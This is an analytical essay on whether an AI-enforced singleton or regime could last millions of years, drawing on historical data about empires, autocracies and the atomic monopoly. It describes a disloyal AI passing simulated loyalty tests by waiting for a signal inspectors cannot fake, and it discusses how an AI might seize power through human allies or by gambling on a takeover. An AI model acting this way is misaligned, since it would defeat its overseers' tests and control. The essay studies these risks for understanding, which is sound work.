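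Dictatorships usually survive the death of a dictator in office. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor concludes that most changes of leader create an opportunity for regime change, but that death in office does not. Anders Sandberg has estimated that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer.

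Succession seems to threaten a regime's beliefs more than its existence. Stalin's heirs, for example, kept the Soviet state but dismantled part of his system. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), called succession the key to the longevity of totalitarian states and thought the great technological danger was anything that helped solve the succession problem. AI might solve it, since software doesn't age and an AI ruler would never have to hand over power. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

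Foreign rivals can topple a totalitarian state by invading it or weaken it by example. The Allies' invasion ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Caplan argues that Soviet officials lost faith in their system because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall behind it, and the exposure demoralizes them. A world government would not have this problem, because there would be no outside world. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that a world in which every government was totalitarian would have the same advantage, because nobody could compare their country with a non-totalitarian one.

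New technology has changed beliefs too. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and farming probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. MacAskill expects such upheavals to stop once a society has invented nearly everything it ever will. Beliefs also change because each generation differs from the last, but people may become able to choose their successors' values. A dictator might then have subjects designed to sincerely approve of the regime, so nobody would need to watch them.

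### Keeping an institution to its purpose

An institution that survived all this would still have to keep the same goals. Finnveden and colleagues explain how it might, starting with the record of what its founders wanted.

Written records leave too much out. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about the moral problems that new technologies raise. Founders with AGI could instead leave behind a mind, either an emulation of one of themselves or an AI that had questioned them at length about awkward cases. The institution would store this mind digitally, use error correction to repair any damage, and keep copies in many places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could then destroy every copy.

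A dominant institution would also need staff who shared its founders' aims. Brain emulations would already have human goals, but people care about themselves in particular, so copies of one person could conflict as each pursued its own happiness. People's values also drift. Finnveden and colleagues therefore prefer purpose-built AI, although nobody yet knows how to align it reliably. They think the institution would face an easier alignment problem than AI companies do, because human-level AI would be enough and would only have to share the founders' values approximately. The AI could also be slow and expensive, since the institution could forbid anything that might outcompete it.

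Even well-aligned staff have to learn, and learning might change what they want. The institution could often reset its workers to a tested state and have them supervised by others who had not had the same experiences. When an unforeseen question came up, it would start a fresh copy of the original mind, give it the relevant facts, and ask. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Whoever prepared the briefing would have considerable influence over the answer. To reduce that influence, the institution could wake many copies, give each one the evidence in a different order, let them argue, and take a vote.

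Inspectors would test the AI staff in simulated crises, making sure that the AI couldn't tell them from real ones. A disloyal AI might evade these tests by behaving perfectly until it saw a signal that the inspectors couldn't fake, such as the factors of a particular enormous number, which they couldn't calculate but the AI could check at once. Finnveden and colleagues would put an AI under extra supervision whenever it received such an input, and would use tools that read its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for such tools could eventually make its AI highly transparent.

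They consider their arguments about storage and defence solid, and those about alignment and drift less certain. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years and is willing to give up growth and new technology, since a stagnant world raises few new questions. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

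### A million years of small risks

Suppose a singleton has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year. Its chance of lasting *n* years is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A regime with a yearly risk of 1% has an even chance of lasting 69 years, and one with a yearly risk of 0.1% has an even chance of lasting 693. For a singleton to have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 100 million, which is a hundred thousand times lower than 0.1%.

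Natural disasters alone would probably end a civilization as fragile as ours within a million years. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that nature poses an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million per year, which leaves a 37% chance of surviving that long. The singleton would have to reduce the risk a hundredfold, which seems feasible. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled, and biological diseases wouldn't affect them.

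The singleton wouldn't have to be this safe from the start. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanence depends on how fast the risk falls. If the leaders have a 10% risk of losing power in the first ten years, and again in each longer period that follows, the yearly risk halves every time, but their chance of lasting a million years is only 17% and keeps shrinking towards zero. If the risk per period also halves, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, their chance of never losing power is about 81%.

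These calculations assume that the risk is known. Suppose the designers are 95% sure they have reduced the yearly risk to 1 in 100 million, but there is a 5% chance that a hidden flaw makes it 1 in 10,000. The institution then has a 94% chance of lasting a million years, and no further protection against the known dangers can raise this above 95%. Testing would reduce the doubt slowly, because showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million trials takes about 300 million trials without a failure. The designers might run that many simulations of a digital mind, but these would cover only the situations they had thought of.

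### Copies that fail together

Redundancy is the usual way to make errors this rare. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1% chance of being wrong when the institution consults it, and the institution follows the majority. With three copies, the probability that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, the probability of a wrong majority is about 1 in 100,000, and each further pair reduces it by a factor of almost 30, so making errors very rare takes only modest extra hardware. Finnveden and colleagues, following work by John von Neumann in the 1950s, note that the hardware needed for each operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

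But the calculation assumes that the copies' errors are independent. The table shows what happens if one error in ten occurs in every copy at once.

| Copies | Failures per million votes, all errors independent | Failures per million votes, one error in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 298 | 1,241 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 1,007 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Adding copies beyond the first few hardly helps. If the institution voted only once a year, keeping the yearly risk to 1 in 100 million would require that the copies share no more than one error in a million.

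Hardware might meet that standard, because a faulty chip in one building doesn't affect chips in another, and a meteor that destroys one site leaves the others intact. Minds are harder to protect because copies of the same AI have the same blind spots and security holes. An argument that persuades one copy to abandon its values will probably persuade them all. Among threats from outsiders, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about hacking, which might cause worldwide damage in a centralized world but couldn't in a divided one.

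They recognize that voting removes only drift that is effectively random. They guard against shared errors by using supervisors who never encounter the corrupting argument and by letting a few worried testers raise the alarm. An alarm stops wrong decisions much more reliably than a majority vote. If any one of three copies can stop a decision, a wrong decision goes through only when all three make the same mistake, which happens at most one time in a million if their errors are independent. About 3% of good decisions would also be stopped, but an institution with no rivals can wait. An alarm still requires at least one copy that hasn't been fooled. Using several AI designs would make this more likely, but it would also make the staff more likely to want different things.

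### Instructions for a world nobody foresaw

Palladium's 2023 essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that no agent could transform the world and keep its values, because any value depends on assumptions about the world that the transformation would undermine. Its example is the American idea of liberty, which was clear in the 18th century but has become ambiguous and in some ways harmful through its own success. An AI that brought rapid progress would outgrow its instructions much sooner, especially if new kinds of mind made the concept of a human person obsolete.

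Finnveden and colleagues would put such questions to the stored mind, which, unlike a text, can answer them. But the mind would first have to learn about the new world, and what it learned might change it. If fresh copies disagreed with one another, or with better-informed versions of themselves, a cautious institution could pick an option that was clearly not disastrous and avoid the subject from then on. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and then technology. Halting them would be safe only while the institution had no rivals, and might eventually be fatal even then, because an institution that stopped inventing too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

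Some values still can't be preserved. Locking in a set of values may violate those same values, or the values may come into conflict with each other when circumstances change. Finnveden and colleagues imagine a regime that wants to keep power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology leads the people to want a different regime, the current one has to give up one of these aims. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that institutions that kept thinking hard about ethics might all reach similar conclusions, in which case the founders' original values would matter much less.

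Palladium also appeals to mathematical logic. Gödel proved that a consistent formal system rich enough to include arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem implies that such a system can't prove, as a general rule, that whatever it proves is true. An agent that acts only on proofs will therefore have trouble showing that it can trust a successor that reasons the same way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, spent some twenty years looking for agents that would provably keep their values, and the essay treats the institute's failure as a sign that the goal is impossible. The failure does suggest that nobody will have a guarantee soon. But the theorems limit only what a system can prove about itself, and it may behave reliably without the proof, just as a pocket calculator adds correctly without being able to prove that arithmetic is consistent.

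### Rot and faction

Hanson, who doubted that one project could outgrow the rest of the world, also questions how well a world government would age. *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, collects examples of systems that decay. Programmers who add features to large software tie together parts that were once separate, until every change takes a lot of work and someone writes a replacement from scratch. Legal codes become tangled in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly, industries with only a few firms innovate less, and empires rise and fall. Ecosystems and competitive industries, by contrast, tend to keep improving. Hanson leaves open which group a world government would belong to.

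He is more definite in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of an earlier book by MacAskill. He argues that immortality doesn't produce stable values, since software is already immortal, yet it rots and its values often change. But software left alone stays exactly as it was. It rots because people keep altering it to suit new hardware and customers. The stored mind at the centre of an institution could therefore stay the same while the working parts around it, which have to adapt, become a mess. Bostrom thought it a mistake to assume that a singleton would be as rigid and inefficient as a large human bureaucracy.

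Decay might not end a singleton, because it would have no competitors to replace it. A rotten program disappears when someone writes a better one, and a declining firm loses its customers to other firms. Hanson himself writes in another Overcoming Bias post that this lack of competition could make it easier for a world government to preserve itself, even if it did harm. He also expects such a government to over-reach and promise more than it can deliver. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, he adds that a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long. He worries more about a competent one run by "futarchy", a system in which people choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies. If its goal were to preserve itself and keep its residents happy, it might suppress every rival while its population dwindled comfortably towards extinction.

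Palladium predicts a more violent end. A large agent has to divide its work among parts, such as an army, an intelligence service and industries, and each part develops its own interests. The parts cooperate when they face a common enemy, so an agent that takes over the world removes the main reason for its own unity. Even if the parts agreed about ultimate values, they would compete for resources and sometimes fight, and war would destroy any value that didn't help win it.

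Svolik's figures on coups fit this account of human regimes. But human officials have their own ambitions and fears, which AI staff that wanted only what the institution wanted would lack. Such staff could still disagree about how to achieve it. The essay's example is a choice between heavy industry and self-replicating nanotechnology. A society might have to build both on a large scale to compare them, and each would then have its own defenders. The institution would need a way of settling such disputes that all its parts accepted even when they lost. If that method failed and a civil war followed, the winner might rule everything, and the world would still have a singleton, though perhaps one with quite different values.

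### Distance and aliens

A singleton that spread to other stars could no longer communicate quickly among its parts. A colony at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth, and one on the far side of the galaxy would wait more than 100,000 years. This problem might arise early. MacAskill calculates that the Sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies too.

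Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in could survive the distance between expeditions. Each expedition would carry an exact copy of the founders' values and rules agreed in advance for settling any differences if two branches met again. The values would last, but a single agency would no longer make the decisions, except in Bostrom's broad sense, in which shared values can count as a single agency.

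Expansion also multiplies the risk of drift. If a million colonies each had a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million of abandoning the original values, one would do so every hundred years on average. The consequences would depend on how easily star systems could be defended. If defence were easy, the breakaway colony and the others couldn't conquer each other. MacAskill thinks this kind of "defence-dominance" could preserve a division of space among many powers indefinitely, which would be a permanent order without a singleton. If attack were easier, a single breakaway colony might bring down the rest. To reduce this risk, a singleton could limit itself to a few neighbouring systems, enough to survive the death of the Sun, and forbid anyone to go further.

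A singleton could still meet aliens, who might be at least as powerful. In his 2022 review, Hanson expects this to happen in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue". Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the main exception to their argument, and they too put first contact billions of years away. But in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. From then on, a singleton that controlled this cluster would never meet outsiders, though it would eventually run out of usable energy. Known physics therefore seems to allow a singleton to last as long as there is anything left to govern, but not literally forever.

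### A ruler who could change things

Even if nobody could overthrow a singleton, its ruler or voters might choose to change it. Ord defines lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues find this hard to apply, because an AI built to dislike a certain change may be able to make it but never do so. They say instead that a feature becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run drops sharply. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which covers events that could easily have gone the other way and whose effects last for a large part of civilization's lifetime. He considers it central to the subject that people may be able to change course but won't.

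Such people would need extraordinary constancy over a million years. A ruler with a 1% chance per century of stepping down has an even chance of doing so within 7,000 years. For a 99% chance of a million years without change, the chance of stepping down would have to be about 1 in a million per century. No one's character is likely to be that steady unless something keeps it from changing.

MacAskill thinks technology might let people edit their own beliefs and preferences and make them permanent. A religious zealot could choose to be forever certain of the faith. A party loyalist might make their loyalty irrevocable to prove how deep it is, and social pressure could lead ordinary people to do the same with their moral convictions. Some preferences would include their own preservation, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to go on having that wish. A dictator who did none of this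 might still reflect and give up power, but nobody could make the dictator listen to opposing arguments.

It is less clear that anyone would want permanence. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody might build an institution they couldn't later change. MacAskill replies, in effect, that people needn't decide on permanence all at once, because anyone who has secured power for a while has reasons to secure it for a little longer. They may even think it reckless to leave the future open if somebody worse could seize it. Rulers have often tried to wipe out rival beliefs, as Pope Innocent III did in a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars. MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. This is a personal judgement, and he isn't confident that the events it depends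 on will happen.

Over time, the world is also more likely to end up in whichever state is hardest to leave. Suppose an open society has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of becoming a stable order, and a stable order has a 1 in 100 million chance each year of dissolving. In the long run, the world would spend 99.999% of its time under some stable order. The calculation does not show which one. MacAskill suggests that it might reflect decisions made long ago. For example, the founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the country leads the way to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders may have shaped the very long-term future without knowing it.

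The same methods could protect a society's ability to change. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to build an institution that could change only through a few processes its founders endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

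## The historical record: past monopolies of power and how long regimes last

Nobody has yet built an institution like the one Finnveden and colleagues describe, so evidence about how one would behave has to come from weaker institutions. In a few past cases one side held an overwhelming lead over everyone else, and historians and political scientists have compiled records of how about two thousand empires, states and regimes ended.

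### The atomic monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was the nearest thing to a decisive strategic advantage in modern times. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates it from the first American test on July 16, 1945, to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two ways the United States might have used those four years to form a singleton. It could have built as many bombs as possible and then threatened or carried out a first strike on the industry a Soviet bomb project would need. Or it could have used its monopoly as leverage to negotiate a strong world authority with sole control of nuclear weapons. Both ideas had supporters at the time.

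In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international body control all dangerous atomic work, inspect every country, and punish violators, with no great power able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it would not surrender its veto in an organization where the Americans could usually outvote it. The plan was effectively dead by the end of the year. Even if it had succeeded, the new body would have governed only one technology, which falls well short of a singleton.

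According to the military historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war, attacking an enemy before it could launch an atomic strike, became widespread after 1945. Leaders who favoured it often spoke cryptically because it offended a strong American belief in never striking first. The mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were blunter. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nick Bostrom*, both recommended a nuclear strike, or the threat of one, to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

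An American strike on the Soviet Union probably would not have worked. Sandboxx points out that the United States used both of its bombs against Japan in August 1945, with the core of a third on its way. It had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 the year after that, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect this to force a surrender or to keep the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. A member of Katja Grace's reading group on *Superintelligence* similarly noted that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

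So the monopoly is weak evidence about restraint. American leaders declined to start a war that would have killed millions and might well have failed. We don't know what they would have done with a weapon that could disarm every rival quickly and without bloodshed.

The case is better evidence about how leads end. Most experts thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected it to take far longer. The majority was right, but according to Asterisk, the test surprised even people whose forecasts had been roughly correct. The Soviet bomb had about the same explosive power as the one dropped on Nagasaki (Carnegie Council, 2010). It closely followed that bomb's design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on from inside the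 American project. Fuchs acted out of political conviction, and Shulman hoped to prevent that kind of leak by staffing a project with copies of a few loyal people.

### Would an AI hold back?

Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI in the American position would be more likely to act than a human group, partly because it might view risk differently. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports his observation that people are wary of staking everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it, because a second fortune would do them less good than the first. An AI might value every additional star system as much as the last. If so, it would take the bet as soon as the odds were slightly better than even.

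People also accept rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefits, or stop once they have enough, and an AI need not do either. People are often unsure what would follow a seizure of power, since revolutions regularly disappoint those who make them. A superintelligence might predict the outcome much better. A better forecaster would avoid Groves's error, for example, and a government that knew in 1945 that its nuclear monopoly would last exactly four years might have felt more pressure to use it. Finally, the members of a human conspiracy have to worry that a smaller group among them will take everything, as in Forethought's example of the 100 equal shareholders. A single AI would not have that worry, though one made up of many copies might.

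The point about risk applies only to an AI whose wants have no upper limit. An AI that could get nearly everything it wanted from a small share of the world's resources would have little reason to gamble on getting the rest. A human launcher with obedient AI would fall somewhere in between. Such a person could still have scruples or be cautious, but would have good forecasts and would not need fellow conspirators.

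### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. Two years later he took Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. One member of Grace's reading group called this an example of a decisive strategic advantage, saying that a few hundred men with better technology had conquered an empire without reinforcements and that Francisco Pizarro soon did the same in Peru.

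Cortés got reinforcements, for instance when he won over most of a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. He also tried to hold the capital with relatively few allies, but Spanish steel, horses and guns were not enough. In June 1520 the city's people drove him out, killing several hundred Spaniards and many more of their allies in a single night.

By the time Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, smallpox, which the Spanish had brought by accident, had killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs were also fighting alongside his force of fewer than a thousand Spaniards. Technology still mattered, because the Spanish built 13 armed ships that cut off the island city's food. In Peru, Pizarro's 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa just after a civil war had divided the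 country. We can't measure how much each cause contributed, but no one has found a case in which the Spanish conquered a large empire by technology alone.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the reading group, thinks this makes the precedent more worrying. An AI could also find allies among people who resented the existing order, and might end up in power after a war between human factions that each believed they were using it. He seems right about the method. It also means that an AI wouldn't need anything like the 10,000-fold gain in productivity that Christiano thought a small team would need to outcompete the world, if enough people were willing to fight for it.

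The conquerors' allies had expected to gain from the victory, but they became subjects of the Spanish king. The Crown also gradually took the government away from Cortés, and in 1535 it installed a viceroy. Spanish rule lasted until 1821, three centuries after the fall of Tenochtitlan, and the conquerors' language and religion have lasted two centuries longer.

### How long empires last

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) analysed 168 empires from the past five thousand years and found a mean lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) covered 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600, with a mean lifespan of 220 years according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*.

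Both found that the lifespans fit an exponential curve, in which the chance of lasting at least *t* years is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the mean. Lifespans follow this curve when the risk of collapse is the same every year, so an empire that has stood for 500 years is no safer than a new one. The table shows what such constant risks imply and, for comparison, the yearly failure rates that Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, calculated for two kinds of autocracy since the Second World War.

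| Sample | Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empires (Ciliberti) | 0.34% | 72% | 3.5% |
| Ancient empires (Arbesman) | 0.45% | 63% | 1.1% |
| Monarchies since 1946 (Geddes and colleagues) | about 2% | 13% | about 2 in a billion |
| Military regimes since 1946 (Geddes and colleagues) | about 13% | about 1 in a million | practically none |

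A larger study challenges the idea that risk stays constant. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied premodern states using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to measure how the risk of death changes with age. The sample covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. An article on the website Resilience reports that two separate databases gave similar results. Scheffer and colleagues suggest possible causes, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, and institutions that enrich a few at everyone else's expense, but their method doesn't distinguish between them.

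The two findings differ less than they seem to, because in both, a state that survives its second century faces a roughly constant risk of ending. Ciliberti also estimated his curve's mean from the same data he used to test it, which makes the curve more likely to fit even if the risk rises with age. Definitions also affect the result, since in his data Rome and Byzantium are one empire but each Chinese dynasty is a new one.

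Neither study found that states became safer with age; their risk of ending either stayed the same or rose. A singleton could reach MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" only if each period of security made the next one safer. Past states also usually had little warning before they ended. In Ciliberti's data, empires that lasted less than three centuries were still at about their greatest extent when they ended.

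### How autocracies end

Dictators, unlike empires, seem to become safer with time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, studied 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, between 1992 and 2019. Of those who reached 20 years in power, 31% died in office, 24% lost power to revolts, and only 10% lost it to coups. Leaders who were at least 65 and had already ruled for 20 years stayed in power for a median of 30 years in total. Staying in power may not itself make a ruler secure, since weak dictators fall early and the ones left after 20 years were probably stronger from the start.

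Coups have also become less of a threat. They accounted for as much as half of all removals of autocrats in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than a tenth in the decade to 2012, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*. The share of autocrats ousted by revolts tripled, from 4% during the Cold War to 12% after it. Svolik's totals, in which insiders did most of the removing, therefore partly reflect Cold War conditions. A recent ruler who replaced disloyal officers with machines would have been guarding against a danger that was already shrinking. But the machines could also protect him from revolts, which often succeed only because officers won't fire on the crowd.

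When a leader does go, the regime often stays. Geddes and colleagues studied 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that only about 45% of leadership changes brought down the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that a regime usually outlasts a dictator who dies in office, but that when the dictator left in any other way, only 43% of regimes survived the following year. Good Authority adds that coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a dictator died in office and in 32% of the years in which one left by other means. These differences also reflect a selection effect, because a ruler who dies in office usually has loyal followers with privileges to protect.

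*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers a longer period, with more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories from 1789 to 2016. Regimes most often ended because the people in charge changed them, for example by turning a monarchy into a republic or granting a colony self-rule. Military coups were a close second and liberalization guided by the government was third, but coups rank first if palace coups and the like are added to military ones. The natural death of a leader was the rarest cause.

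Better defences may therefore not be enough to make a regime permanent. Loyal guards might stop coups, uprisings and invasions, but they don't stop a government from changing its own rules. Some past changes of this kind were concessions that rulers made under pressure, and a ruler with no one to fear might not make them. But a singleton could still end by changing its own rules, even if nothing else could end it, unless the ruler or the AI staff could not or would not change.

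These counts depend heavily on how one decides whether a regime is still the same one. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran between 1925 and 1979 as one continuous monarchy, while Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Allied invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 487 autocratic and democratic periods. Any claim that a singleton would last a million years has the same problem, because a world government might keep its name and territory while everything its founders cared about disappeared.

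### Succession and outside example

Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008) is mainly about this second kind of change. He asks whether the main totalitarian states of the twentieth century were inherently short-lived or ended by an accident that later rulers could learn to avoid. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the others softened after a founder or dominant leader died. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

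Caplan attributes the end of past totalitarian regimes to succession and the example of richer, freer countries. A world government that solved succession would face neither problem, since there would be no countries outside it. On Econlib (2008), he quotes his own estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more, though he admits that this involves guesswork. He also warns that people who want to unite the world against other catastrophes may be creating a worse one.

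A regime can soften after a dictator's death without falling, as China did under Deng while remaining under Communist rule. So the studies showing that most regimes survive such deaths need not contradict him. Jones and Olken (2004), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used the deaths of leaders in office as a natural experiment, because the timing of a death is largely a matter of chance. They found that countries' economic growth changed after these deaths, mainly in autocracies, and that it tended to improve when an autocrat died. Who runs a country can therefore matter a good deal even when its institutions survive.

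Still, Caplan has very few cases, and one of the clearest is evidence against his view of succession. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, without softening much. It also kept its people unusually isolated, which fits the other half of his theory. Perhaps outside example matters more than succession, or perhaps hereditary regimes are better at choosing heirs who have nothing to gain from reform.

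### What would change without rivals

The historical record suggests that no regime lasts, but no past regime had removed all its rivals or had staff whose loyalty it could copy. The disagreement is over how much of the risk that ended past regimes would disappear if a singleton had neither rivals nor disloyal staff.

Ciliberti's explanation for the constant risk is that an empire competes with neighbours that keep adapting, so surviving for centuries gives it no lasting safety. This supports the reply, because without neighbours the risk should fall. But in a computer simulation of Old World history, described in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, growing states annexed only about 70% of the simulated states. The other 30% collapsed from within, when the population grew until there were too few positions for everyone who expected to belong to the elite. Larger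 states had fewer rivals able to invade them, but they did not last correspondingly longer. They were more likely to collapse from within instead, and all of the largest empires did.

The simulation can't prove that real empires fell for this reason, since its designer built the mechanism in. It does show that removing rivals need not make a state last much longer if it can still fail in some other way. AI staff would not compete for positions unless somebody gave them ambitions, so this failure might not affect a singleton run by machines. A singleton that still had a human elite would have to deal with it.

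The Tokugawa shoguns of Japan came closer than most rulers to having no rivals. They defeated their last serious domestic opponents in 1615, then barred nearly all foreigners and forbade most Japanese to travel abroad. Their rule lasted about 250 years and collapsed within 15 years of the arrival of an American fleet in 1853. The timing suggests outside pressure matters, but the regime's lifespan was ordinary for an empire. One case can't show how long it would have lasted if no fleet had come.

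If a singleton eliminated 95% of the risk of collapse that past empires faced, its expected lifespan would rise from about 300 years to about 6,000. An expected lifespan of a million years would require eliminating 99.97% of the risk, and a 99% chance of lasting that long would require eliminating 99.9997%. History supports the view that having a loyal staff and no rivals would help a singleton last, perhaps enormously. But it can't show that the remaining risk would be so small, because the record wouldn't include causes of collapse that take tens of thousands of years to appear.

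### From bands to a world state

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis relies on a different historical trend, the long growth of human societies from bands to international bodies. The trend is real, but its recent direction is unclear. The great colonial empires broke up after 1945, and membership of the United Nations has risen from 51 states to 193. International bodies have also multiplied, but members can usually leave them, and the most powerful members can ignore them.

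The trend also hides many reversals. All the empires in Arbesman's sample fell, and larger units became more common only because new ones kept replacing those that fell. This need not be a serious problem for Bostrom, since he claims only that a singleton will form eventually. If one attempt produced an order that could not fall apart, it would not matter how many earlier attempts had failed. But then the hypothesis depends on the durability argument and can't be used to support it.

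Bostrom suggests that a catastrophe might speed up unification, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. The atomic bomb was a test of that idea under favourable conditions. The war had just ended, the danger was obvious, and the only country with the weapon offered to give it up. Even so, the two strongest powers could not agree on who should disarm first.

What made societies grow also matters. Ciliberti cites a model by Peter Turchin in which strong states arise from the interaction between settled peoples and the nomads around them. If large states formed mainly because people needed protection from outsiders, no outsiders would be left to fear at the last step to a world state, so that step would need another cause, such as conquest by a power with a decisive lead.

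## Arguments about motives: how far the launcher's values would decide the outcome

Suppose somebody launches an intelligence explosion, gains a decisive lead, and builds an institution that avoids the collapse that ended every past empire. There is an argument that this person's motives would then decide everything. A dictator today relies on ministers, generals, tax collectors and soldiers, who don't carry out every order fully, and foreign governments resist some of what they do carry out. A launcher with an obedient superintelligence would need none of those people and would face no foreign governments, so the character of one person, or a small group, would determine what happened to everyone else.

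The argument works only if the launcher can direct the system. If the machine ends up pursuing something its makers never wanted, their good or bad intentions have no effect on the result.

### What a good launcher is worth

How much the launcher's values matter depends on how likely the launcher is to succeed in directing the system. Suppose a future with nothing of value in it scores 0 and the best possible future scores 1. Launcher A's rule would score 0.9 and launcher B's 0.3, while a system nobody can direct would produce a future that scores 0, whoever built it. If direction succeeds with probability *q*, a launch by A scores 0.9*q* on average and a launch by B scores 0.3*q*, so having A instead of B adds 0.6*q*.

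| Chance that direction succeeds | A launches | B launches | Gain from having A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.855 | 0.285 | 0.57 |

Even a launcher with very good values shouldn't always hurry to launch first. Suppose A can beat B only by hurrying, and hurrying cuts A's chance of success from 50% to 10%. A's launch then has an expected value of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for a careful launch by B. A should hurry only if its chance of success stays above a third of B's.

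Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that *q* was close to zero for everybody. Without a technical solution to alignment, he wrote, a designer's intentions would be "irrelevant to the outcome". A machine trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces whether its designer had good or bad intentions. He compared arguing about which values to give an AI to planning the victory party before the revolution has any prospect of winning. But he thought the choice would matter eventually, since most successful revolutions go on to wreak havoc.

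Yudkowsky still held this view two decades later. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and his co-author Nate Soares answer no to the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* An AI's preferences, they write, "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". They point out that Chernobyl's operators had a safety manual and a reactor that physicists understood, while AI engineers have no equivalent of either.

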